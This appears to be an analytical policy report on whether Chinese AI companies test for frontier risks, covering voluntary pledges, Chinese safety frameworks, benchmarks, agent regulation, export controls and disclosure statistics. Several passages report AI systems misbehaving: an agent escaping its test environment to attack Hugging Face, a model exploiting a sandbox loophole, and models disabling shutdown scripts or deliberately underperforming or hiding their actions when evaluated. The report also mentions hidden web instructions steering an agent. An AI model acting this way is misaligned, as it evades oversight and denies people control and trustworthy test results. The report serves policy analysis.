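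In July 2025, companies renewed the pledge at the World AI Conference, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. According to AI Frontiers, the new text put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. DeepSeek, which had signed in 2024, did not renew the pledge. It may have changed its mind or simply skipped the event. Its absence does not cancel the 2024 pledge, but it does make that pledge weaker evidence of the company's current policy.

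The Seoul promise is easier to check, and METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, supports AI Frontiers' finding that no Chinese signatory had kept it. The list names 12 companies that had published a framework and six that had agreed to publish one but had not. Those six are Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. So 12 of the 17 signatories from outside China had published a framework, compared with none of the three from China. Three companies are too few to generalise much from, and they could still publish late, as Nvidia did after an earlier copy of METR's list included it among those that had published nothing.

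Z.ai's position may have changed since then. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that the company had published a safety framework and begun to implement it. This conflicts with METR's list, unless Z.ai published its framework after METR compiled that copy. The institute based at least some of its entries on companies' survey answers, so it may also have counted something that METR would not.

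A year later Z.ai and Concordia AI co-wrote a more substantial document, the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai. The contributors sort models into three zones. A developer can release the full weights of a green-zone model. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers at first, and it should suspend the release of a red-zone model. This comes close to what Z.ai promised in Seoul, since it ties levels of danger to decisions about release. But the contributors present it as guidance for open-weight developers in general, not as rules that bind Z.ai. The framework would be much better evidence about Z.ai if the company announced which zone each of its models falls into.

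### The Shanghai laboratory's framework and tests

The most developed Chinese work on frontier risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, and the two issued version 2.0 a year later. Tse and colleagues, whose own framework is a companion to version 2.0, explain that a red line marks an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line is an early warning that a developer needs stronger safeguards. A model in the green zone can be deployed with standard measures, one in the yellow zone needs extra safeguards and explicit authorisation, and one in the red zone needs extraordinary steps such as restrictions on its development.

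Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. These cover the standard frontier risks except radiological and nuclear weapons, so Chinese developers have had a detailed domestic scheme to work from since 2025.

To assess a model's risk, evaluators consider what it can do (the enabling capability), who or what might cause harm with it (the threat source) and where it operates (the deployment environment). For example, the ability to find software flaws is more worrying in a model that criminals can download and run unsupervised than in one that a company monitors on its own servers.

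The laboratory then applied the scheme. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory evaluated Chinese and foreign models and placed them all in the green or yellow zones. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and for deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone.

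The Shanghai AI Laboratory published an updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026. The researchers made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and tested whether models could persuade other models. They also studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tried ways to reduce several of these dangers. The new edition covers five areas. It drops biological and chemical risks and collusion, so it covers weapons less than the first edition did.

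These are real tests of frontier risks by a Chinese state-backed body, and they show that the expertise exists in China and that officials tolerate public discussion of the results. But AI Frontiers judged the Chinese work to be at a much earlier stage than its British and American equivalents. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) caution in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the quality and nature of Chinese institutes' evaluations are sometimes unclear. A green result means the laboratory's researchers did not get a model to do something dangerous, but a better-equipped team might have succeeded.

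The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has built a broader test, *ForesightSafety Bench*. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from Chinese and American developers on questions and tasks covering 94 kinds of risk, with and without jailbreaks. Nearly all did well on basic content safety, which here includes refusing to help with weapons or hacking, but much worse on risky behaviour by autonomous agents, dangerous scientific knowledge and existential risks such as self-replication. Claude models ranked safest overall, with DeepSeek and OpenAI models level with them or close behind.

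Tong and colleagues suggest that models do best on content harms because people defined those harms first and have scrutinised them longest. American models show the same unevenness without going through the CAC's filing process, which weakens the case for blaming that process. Chinese models are still weak on frontier risks, however.

### Institutes without power over companies

In his part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo argues that Beijing is spreading AI safety work across a network of specialised bodies, as it has done in semiconductors and biotechnology. He thinks foreign observers who ask where China's AI safety institute is have been asking the wrong question. The Shanghai AI Laboratory supplies the technical tools, including OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on international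 evaluation standards, and the Beijing institute behind ForesightSafety Bench works out which frontier risks deserve attention. CAICT and TC260 contribute standards.

Triolo considers the Shanghai laboratory especially well placed because it trains large models itself. Its engineers know how safety training affects a model's other abilities and how a benchmark can become contaminated when its questions leak into training data. Evaluators who only send prompts to a finished product have a harder time learning this.

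The main weakness in his account, as he acknowledges, is that there is little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Z.ai, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. Its independence is also doubtful, because it evaluates other developers' products while developing its own models, receiving government support and running commercial operations.

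Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test frontier models itself, although several of its members do. Those members test for problems ranging from answers that harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. AI Frontiers reported that in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

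The institutes' work therefore shows that people in China study frontier risks, but it doesn't settle the critics' question about the companies. It would count in the companies' favour if developers gave the institutes their models before release and changed their plans when the results were bad. They wouldn't need a law to do this. British and American institutes carry out evaluations through companies based in their countries, and a Chinese developer could already invite the Shanghai laboratory to evaluate its models. If any developer does so privately, outsiders are in the same position as with DeepSeek's reported tests.

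There is some evidence that company staff accept the principle of testing for frontier risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends dangerous-capability tests and red teaming before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with capability thresholds set in advance. Its contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, Baidu and Huawei. The paper does not commit them or their companies to these recommendations, because it states that its conclusions do not represent the position of any individual or institution. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance do not appear on the list of contributors.

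In the same report, the writing group ranks criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they have already caused considerable harm, and it considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe poorly understood. A company could cite this to justify spending most of its effort on everyday harms, but not to justify skipping the tests, since the group wants them for catastrophic risks in particular.

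### Whether Chinese models are too weak to be dangerous

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies increasingly debate. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach a level where they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, relays the remarks from Reuters in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) and argues that accelerating the race is the wrong answer. Huawei sells the chips that many Chinese developers would need to speed up, so Xu has a commercial interest in their doing so.

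His premise is still worth taking seriously, and it has some support from the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 tests, in which no model had crossed even the early-warning line for cyber offence. There is also a respectable argument for testing weaker models less. Tse and colleagues write that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, and they recommend lighter measures for releases well below the frontier. DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy uses a similar principle, allowing the company to publish the weights of any model less capable than the best existing open-weight one, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026).

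How long this excuse lasts depends on the size of the gap. Mozilla's estimate of a little over four months covers open-weight models in general, and the gap could be wider or narrower for cyberattacks. If the estimate roughly holds for hacking, open-weight models would match the best American models of July 2026 by about the end of November. That July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. The agent may have run on a model that OpenAI had not yet released, which open-weight models would take somewhat longer to match. Even so, a Chinese developer that waits until the danger is obvious to start building its tests will probably finish them too late.

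The risks Xu describes already appear to have reached Chinese companies. Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 capable enough to justify a staged release. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". She also reports that the US firm Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, during a cybersecurity test. American companies were worrying about this kind of behaviour before the Hugging Face attack, though none of it amounts to a catastrophe.

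The comparison with American models also leaves out that a company selling access to a closed model can monitor its customers and ban attackers, while a company that releases its weights cannot do this to people who download them. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also want developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could get an open-weight model to do after retraining it, which developers cannot estimate from the model's position in a general ranking.

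## The case that the rules are widening to frontier risks

Some observers think that both critics and defenders of Chinese companies are wrong to treat compliance and frontier safety as alternatives. The companies follow the state closely, and the state is paying more attention to frontier risks, so compliance work may come to include work on those risks.

In a talk from around autumn 2024, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI explained how China's rules could widen to cover frontier risks. She accepted that the binding rules had so far concentrated on social stability and data security. But she said they had also given regulators two tools that could serve other purposes, the algorithm registry and the safety self-assessment. If officials began to worry that AI could help develop biological weapons, she said, they could plausibly ask developers to cover that risk in the self-assessments they already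 submit.

The CAC could easily add a frontier-risk category to the existing standard, and companies that already prepare 2,000 test questions could prepare a hundred more. But these questions would only test whether a model refuses. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires people who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and a provincial internet regulator probably employs few of them. The filing requirement also covers only public services, so a wider self-assessment would still miss models that a company uses only internally, and probably those it releases as weights without offering a public service.

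Regulators have not yet used the filing this way, and TC260 dropped its one sentence on long-term risks when it wrote the national standard. Most of the evidence that the rules are widening therefore comes from other documents, which have less legal force.

| Document | Date | Frontier risks it addresses | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Loss of control, among others | Advisory; superseded |
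| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | CBRN weapons, loss of control, misuse of open models | Advisory; superseded |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | 10 February 2026 | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse | Voluntary |
| Policy on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Policy guidance |
| National standard for agent safety | Project reported on 28 July 2026 | Agents that exceed their permissions or depart from their instructions | Mandatory once issued; still being drafted |
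| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks | Advisory; current |
| Revised export catalogue | 16 October 2026 | Offensive cyber tools | Draft, with a binding interim duty to register exports |

### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 released the first framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, provides the English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260 treated loss of control as a distant possibility. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the concern was that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and that nobody could rule out its competing with humans for control.

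The second version followed a year later. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* links to the CAC's statement on it, dated 15 September 2025. The new version kept the takeover scenario and added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 is much more detailed on catastrophic risks. Version 2.0 warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and tells developers to exclude sensitive material in these fields from their training data. To address loss of control, it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" that people could use in extreme situations. It also says that open-source models will make it easier for criminals to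 train malicious models, but its only remedy is to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.

The advice on training data goes further than the filing standard, which has no instruction to remove weapons knowledge. But a developer needs to follow only the standard to get its chatbot approved.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. It cites industry reports that some models have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and that others have deliberately done worse on a task, or hidden what they had done, after noticing they were being evaluated. It adds that models trying to improve their test scores have broken out of isolation and into real outside systems. It names no company, but this last example closely resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The framework concludes that such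 behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt a model and to trust the results of safety tests.

The preface to version 3.0 also says that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Another passage describes agents that, while pursuing a legitimate task, form the intention to attack a network and carry out the attack themselves. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users may remove the safety mechanisms from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Western critics make a similar point about DeepSeek's releases.

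Version 3.0 also has a chapter of guidance for model developers, separate from its chapters on deploying and running models. Its advice therefore covers model development, which the *Interim Measures* regulate only if the developer serves the public.

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it, as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reports. He thinks companies also have a commercial reason to follow it, since users will trust them more. The CAC already judges companies by the filing standard, which is also formally a recommendation. If it started using Framework 3.0 in the same way, the framework's advisory status would matter much less.

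Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the US. They also expect control of political content to remain the main driver of binding rules. The two predictions could both be right, since a regulator can add new duties without changing its priorities, but together they suggest that binding rules on catastrophic risks will come after those on political content. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and does not rank them by importance to the Communist Party.

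The list in version 3.0 is just as broad. Its inherent safety risks include foreign export controls cutting off China's supply of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean column, says the document includes all the catastrophic risks debated in the US Congress and adds ideological security, cognitive warfare and the constraints of carbon neutrality. A company or official could therefore do a lot of work under the framework without addressing weapons or loss of control.

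Officials' comments at its launch, reported in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), suggest what might come first. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said that compliance testing had gaps and urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Better guardrail tests would help against misuse, and third-party verification would address the weakness of letting companies assess themselves. But the article doesn't report either official calling for tests of what a model could do with its guardrails removed.

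### Agents

The rules have developed fastest for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, describes the official reaction. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and TC260 drafted a practice guide covering OpenClaw's use from installation to removal.

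On 8 May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents in general. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. It also calls for developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

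CNA describes the guidelines on AI agents as rules that require developers to act, but Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary, calls them a policy document. The commentary's description seems more accurate, because the document's Chinese title means "implementation opinions" and much of the text promotes the technology. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the document identifies 19 typical uses for agents, in fields from scientific research to consumer spending. The guidelines set out what regulators want from companies, but the published accounts mention no test that a company has to pass.

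"Loss of control" also has a narrower meaning here than in the frameworks' takeover scenarios. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. Some of the measures that prevent this, such as narrow permissions and human approval for risky actions, would also make it harder for a more capable agent to escape. They would be less effective against an agent trying to get around them, because a model that deceives its testers could behave well until it has the access it needs.

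China's standards authority has approved a project to write a mandatory national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*, under plan number 20263116-Q-252 (the Q means mandatory). People's Posts and Telecommunications News, an industry newspaper, reported the approval on 28 July 2026 in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* and called the standard the world's first mandatory one for agent safety. The CAC is responsible for the standard, and China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national cybersecurity emergency team lead the drafting.

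According to the newspaper, the standard will turn broad safety red lines into technical requirements that inspectors can test, and these will provide a legal basis for supervision and market access. If so, the standard could become a condition of market access for agents, as the filing is for chatbots. It is also based on the premise that risk has spread from what AI outputs to what it does on its own, which the 31 content categories don't cover. This is the best evidence that binding rules are widening, but no draft appears to be public yet, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests will be.

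The standard will cover agents offered to the public, which limits what it can do about loss of control. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was in a test environment, not on sale. A Chinese agent that did the same during an internal evaluation would apparently fall outside the standard, even if the company had to comply later when it sold the agent to the public.

Chinese authorities went from a first warning about OpenClaw to a mandatory-standard project in under six months. They can evidently move quickly when a danger is visible and affects many users. China has had no comparable episode involving biological weapons, and if regulators wait for one, they will act only after the harm has occurred.

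Companies have meanwhile made more voluntary promises. Thirteen signed commitments on agent safety in early February, according to AI Safety in China. In November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a self-discipline pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The pact covers trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. If earlier pledges are a guide, parts of it may reappear in official rules.

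### Who writes the standards

TC260 used to handle AI in a working group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies. On 20 March 2026 it announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group (WG9). Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs. The other three vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

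Zhou directs a laboratory that already has red lines and tests for frontier risks but no known power over other developers. His appointment matters because he now chairs the group that will write standards for them. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results.

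The committee's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, are more conventional:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security capabilities
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Agent safety and guardrails overlap with frontier risks, but there is no separate item for dangerous capabilities or CBRN weapons. AI Safety in China suggests watching whether WG9 updates the committee's January 2025 plan for future standards, which implements Framework 1.0. That would be a good test of the widening view because including a risk in the plan, unlike mentioning it in a framework, commits people to drafting something that companies can follow.

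Much of the public evidence for this view comes from Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China and employs Ng. Concordia co-wrote the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework and wants Chinese institutions to take frontier risks more seriously, so it has some reason to emphasise progress. But its newsletter also openly reports the gaps, as in its account of CAICT's benchmark.

### CAICT's benchmark

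CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The original version covered content safety, resistance to adversarial attacks and the safety of applications. The benchmark has reached more companies than most academic benchmarks because CAICT recruits companies with the AI Industry Alliance. Companies register their models, CAICT tests the models, and participants in the 2026 round receive certificates.

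The published 2025 results covered less than the 2024 plan. AI Safety in China says they dealt only with hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) and the security of coding models. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, withdrew his initial view that the benchmark had shrunk and concentrated heavily on hallucination. He had missed detailed tests of coding models. Neither account of the 2025 results mentions tests for CBRN misuse or loss of control.

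The coding tests, released in July 2025, included two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT, which is state-backed, therefore seems willing to publish bad news about three leading developers. But it anonymizes most of the results it publishes, so customers often can't tell which models to avoid and developers have less reason to be embarrassed.

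Version 2.0 of CAICT's benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, adds a category for frontier safety, which includes model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Two other new categories cover agents and specific sectors such as energy and finance. On paper, companies now have an official Chinese benchmark for most of what critics say they neglect.

The testing does not yet cover everything in the plan. In the first results for 2026, agents that run on users' own devices rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, as one would expect if developers had trained mainly for content rules. The categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and AI Safety in China could not say when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks. The 2026 tests that Ding picked out include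 coding models, smartphones and development platforms, but nothing on biological weapons or deception.

Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. The benchmark would have more influence if the CAC accepted its certificates in a filing, or refused filings without them.

### The draft export ban

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if the technology meets specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that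 uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence.

The ministry's explanation sounds like frontier safety policy. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026), its spokesperson said that such tools could endanger national security and humanity's common security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them, and that the controls would keep AI under human control. The comment period closed on 15 November, and Akin still described the revision as a proposal on 20 November. However, the package's requirement that exporters register any export of the listed technologies has been in force since 16 October.

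An export ban could encourage some testing, even though it does not stop a company from building an offensive tool or using it in China. A company that sells coding agents abroad would need to know whether its technology crosses the threshold for malicious code. It could find out only by measuring what the technology can do, which would be a dangerous-capability test done for compliance. Whether companies run such tests depends on how the final text defines the thresholds and whether officials ask for evidence.

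The draft also contains something that China's safety rules lack, which is a set of triggers based on how large or capable a model is. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporting a large model's core technology would require a licence if the model meets any of three conditions:

1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.
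2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, since the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third is so broad that a model might need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest in the world. That makes more sense for a rule that protects valuable technology than for a safety rule, and ChinaTalk also considers the controls on frontier models to be mainly about intellectual property.

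The draft's treatment of openness suggests that its licensing rules for large models are not mainly meant to prevent misuse. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases and plans to exempt technology that is already public, but a regulator worried mainly about misuse would be most cautious about weights that anyone can download. The ban on malicious-code tools fits a safety motive much better than the licensing rules.

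### Duties that depend on what a model can do

The research firm SemiAnalysis has reportedly raised a more basic objection to the view that the rules are widening to frontier risks. It says China's binding rules govern applications and impose no duties based on how capable a model is.

This is correct about the filing, which exempts internal models however capable they are. Judging by its announced scope, it is also correct about the agent standard. The export draft is a partial exception, but it concerns whether a model is leaving the country, not whether it is safe. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, made a similar point in an interview. According to ChinAI's summary, she said that frontier regulation in China does not require regular red teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

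Framework 3.0 partly answers the objection by counting capability as a risk factor. It recommends grading risk by how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. But this is advice, and a grade does not by itself require a developer to do anything.

A national AI law could create such a duty. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and two groups of scholars have since written their own versions. Ng found that both set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. In 2026 the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences went further and proposed requiring developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and prevent "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life. The government has adopted neither text. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry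 official, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, but research is still some way from a bill.

The scholars' versions that Ng described also listed exemptions for open-source AI. If a law kept these exemptions and defined open source to include open weights, it might exempt DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai from duties that critics want them to have. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that open-source models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. They want a permanent centre to assess such models and sort them by capability and potential spread. AI Safety in China describes their proposals as unusually concrete.

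*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, the paper that said Chinese companies were not testing for dangerous capabilities, proposes another way for the rules to cover frontier risks. China organises its response to disasters in four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The authorities are extending this system to AI, but the paper finds that they have not yet settled how prevention and warning would work. It suggests using frontier safety policies for these two phases, like those companies promised in Seoul. A developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities before deployment and decide in advance what safeguards each level of danger requires.

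The proposal suits Chinese institutions better than a direct copy of a foreign law would. Ng noted that official study materials co-edited by Xi Jinping for the Communist Party's July 2024 plenum treat AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside biological security and natural disasters. Officials who plan for epidemics and floods already set warning levels and decide in advance who must act at each one.

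A binding version would need a trigger, a test, a threshold and a consequence. For example, the government could take the trigger from the export draft and apply the duty to any model with at least two trillion parameters. Before releasing the model or giving it wide access to internal systems, the developer would have to test it, with its safeguards removed, for help with pathogens, autonomous hacking and attempts to evade control. Each risk would have its own threshold, so that good results on the others could not offset a dangerous one. If a model crossed the pathogen threshold, the developer could not release its weights openly and would have to notify a named authority within a fixed time.

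A two-trillion-parameter threshold would be easy to check, but ChinaTalk warns that developers could stay just under it, and a smaller model might be more dangerous than a larger one. A rule that applied only at public launch would leave the same gap as the filing. Someone competent would also have to verify the tests, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could do this only if the law gave it access to other developers' unreleased models. For open-weight models, nearly all the benefit would have to come from prevention and warning, because an emergency team cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

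## What companies publish about safety tests

Chinese law does not require developers to publish safety test results, so each company decides what to disclose. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported how often nine Chinese developers had disclosed anything specific about their safety tests. The nine are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent, ByteDance, the search company Baidu, and the start-ups MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express.

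| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of those, a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Left over by subtraction | 13 | 1.5% |

The researchers read model cards (short documents that describe a model), launch notes and technical reports. They looked for a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count.

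The other 13 releases presumably came with some statement about safety that didn't meet this rule, such as a general claim or a result that the researchers couldn't tie to one model. Counting all 13 would raise the share only to 5.1 percent.

The rule also leaves out some real tests, such as those CAICT publishes without naming the model, as ChinAI has described. Research papers are different from test results. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese AI safety output grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. A paper on detecting deception in language models may be valuable, but a customer can't learn from it whether the model they are about to install is deceptive.

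Of the 31 releases with safety test results, 22 had them only after launch. Late results help least with open-weight models, because people have already downloaded them.

### What the 3.6 percent leaves out

SemiAnalysis counted every release equally and, according to Arab48, did not extend a flagship model's results to other sizes and versions in the same family. This is strict but defensible, since a smaller version may refuse less reliably than the flagship. However, it makes the percentage depend heavily on how many versions of a model a company releases. A developer that publishes results for its only model scores 100 percent, but with the same testing it would score 10 percent if it released that model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies name and number their versions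 differently.

If the 857 releases included 90 flagships, ten per company, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different flagship, about a third of flagships would have a published result. The 90 is made up, and the real share could be much lower, but the example shows that an industry could publish results for a fair number of its main models and still cover only 3.6 percent of its releases. Concordia AI's more favorable count, in which five of ten leading Chinese developers had recently published some safety evaluation, is compatible with the 3.6 percent figure.

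The total includes 116 research models, which a company may never have meant for ordinary users. Leaving them out would raise the share to at most 4.2 percent. The total also includes models from as far back as 2021, before any developer had a model that could plausibly help with a bioweapon, so there was no reason to expect dangerous-capability tests that year.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but counting every small or experimental American release would probably give a low percentage too. So the 3.6 percent figure can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

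### Dangerous-capability tests

Most of what SemiAnalysis counted as a safety result need not concern frontier risks. A toxicity score, for example, would qualify. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This separate finding on dangerous capabilities is more important for the critics' case. Some models may still have had published tests in one or two of those areas. Model variants can't explain the finding, because one flagship with published tests in all three areas would have changed it.

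The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) allows a comparison across countries. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recorded which dangerous-capability tests each of nine companies had reported for one flagship model by early June. The table covers seven of the nine companies.

| Model | Chemical and biological tests | Cyber tests |
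|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Attempts by experts to get dangerous help, virology tasks, evading DNA-order screening | Hacking challenges, reproducing known software flaws, attacking Firefox |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols, protein and DNA design | Hacking challenges, simulated networks, attacks on hardened software |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Questions on laboratory protocols, cloning and dual-use chemistry | Two public benchmarks |
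| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | One benchmark score, not presented as a risk assessment |
| V4 (DeepSeek) | None reported | None reported |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | None reported | None reported |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | None reported | None reported |

The American documents report tests of what a model knows and can do, rather than whether it refuses requests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished questions about fixing failed virology experiments. In another test, it compared the model's answers about laboratory protocols with those of 19 people with doctorates. Anthropic tested versions of Claude that it had not trained to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model knows. Its outside experts found that Claude was good at combining published research but weak at tasks that needed a new approach.

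Such tests can also produce results a company might not want. Meta concluded that, without safeguards, its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published enough for outsiders to tell whether their models would have met a similar threshold.

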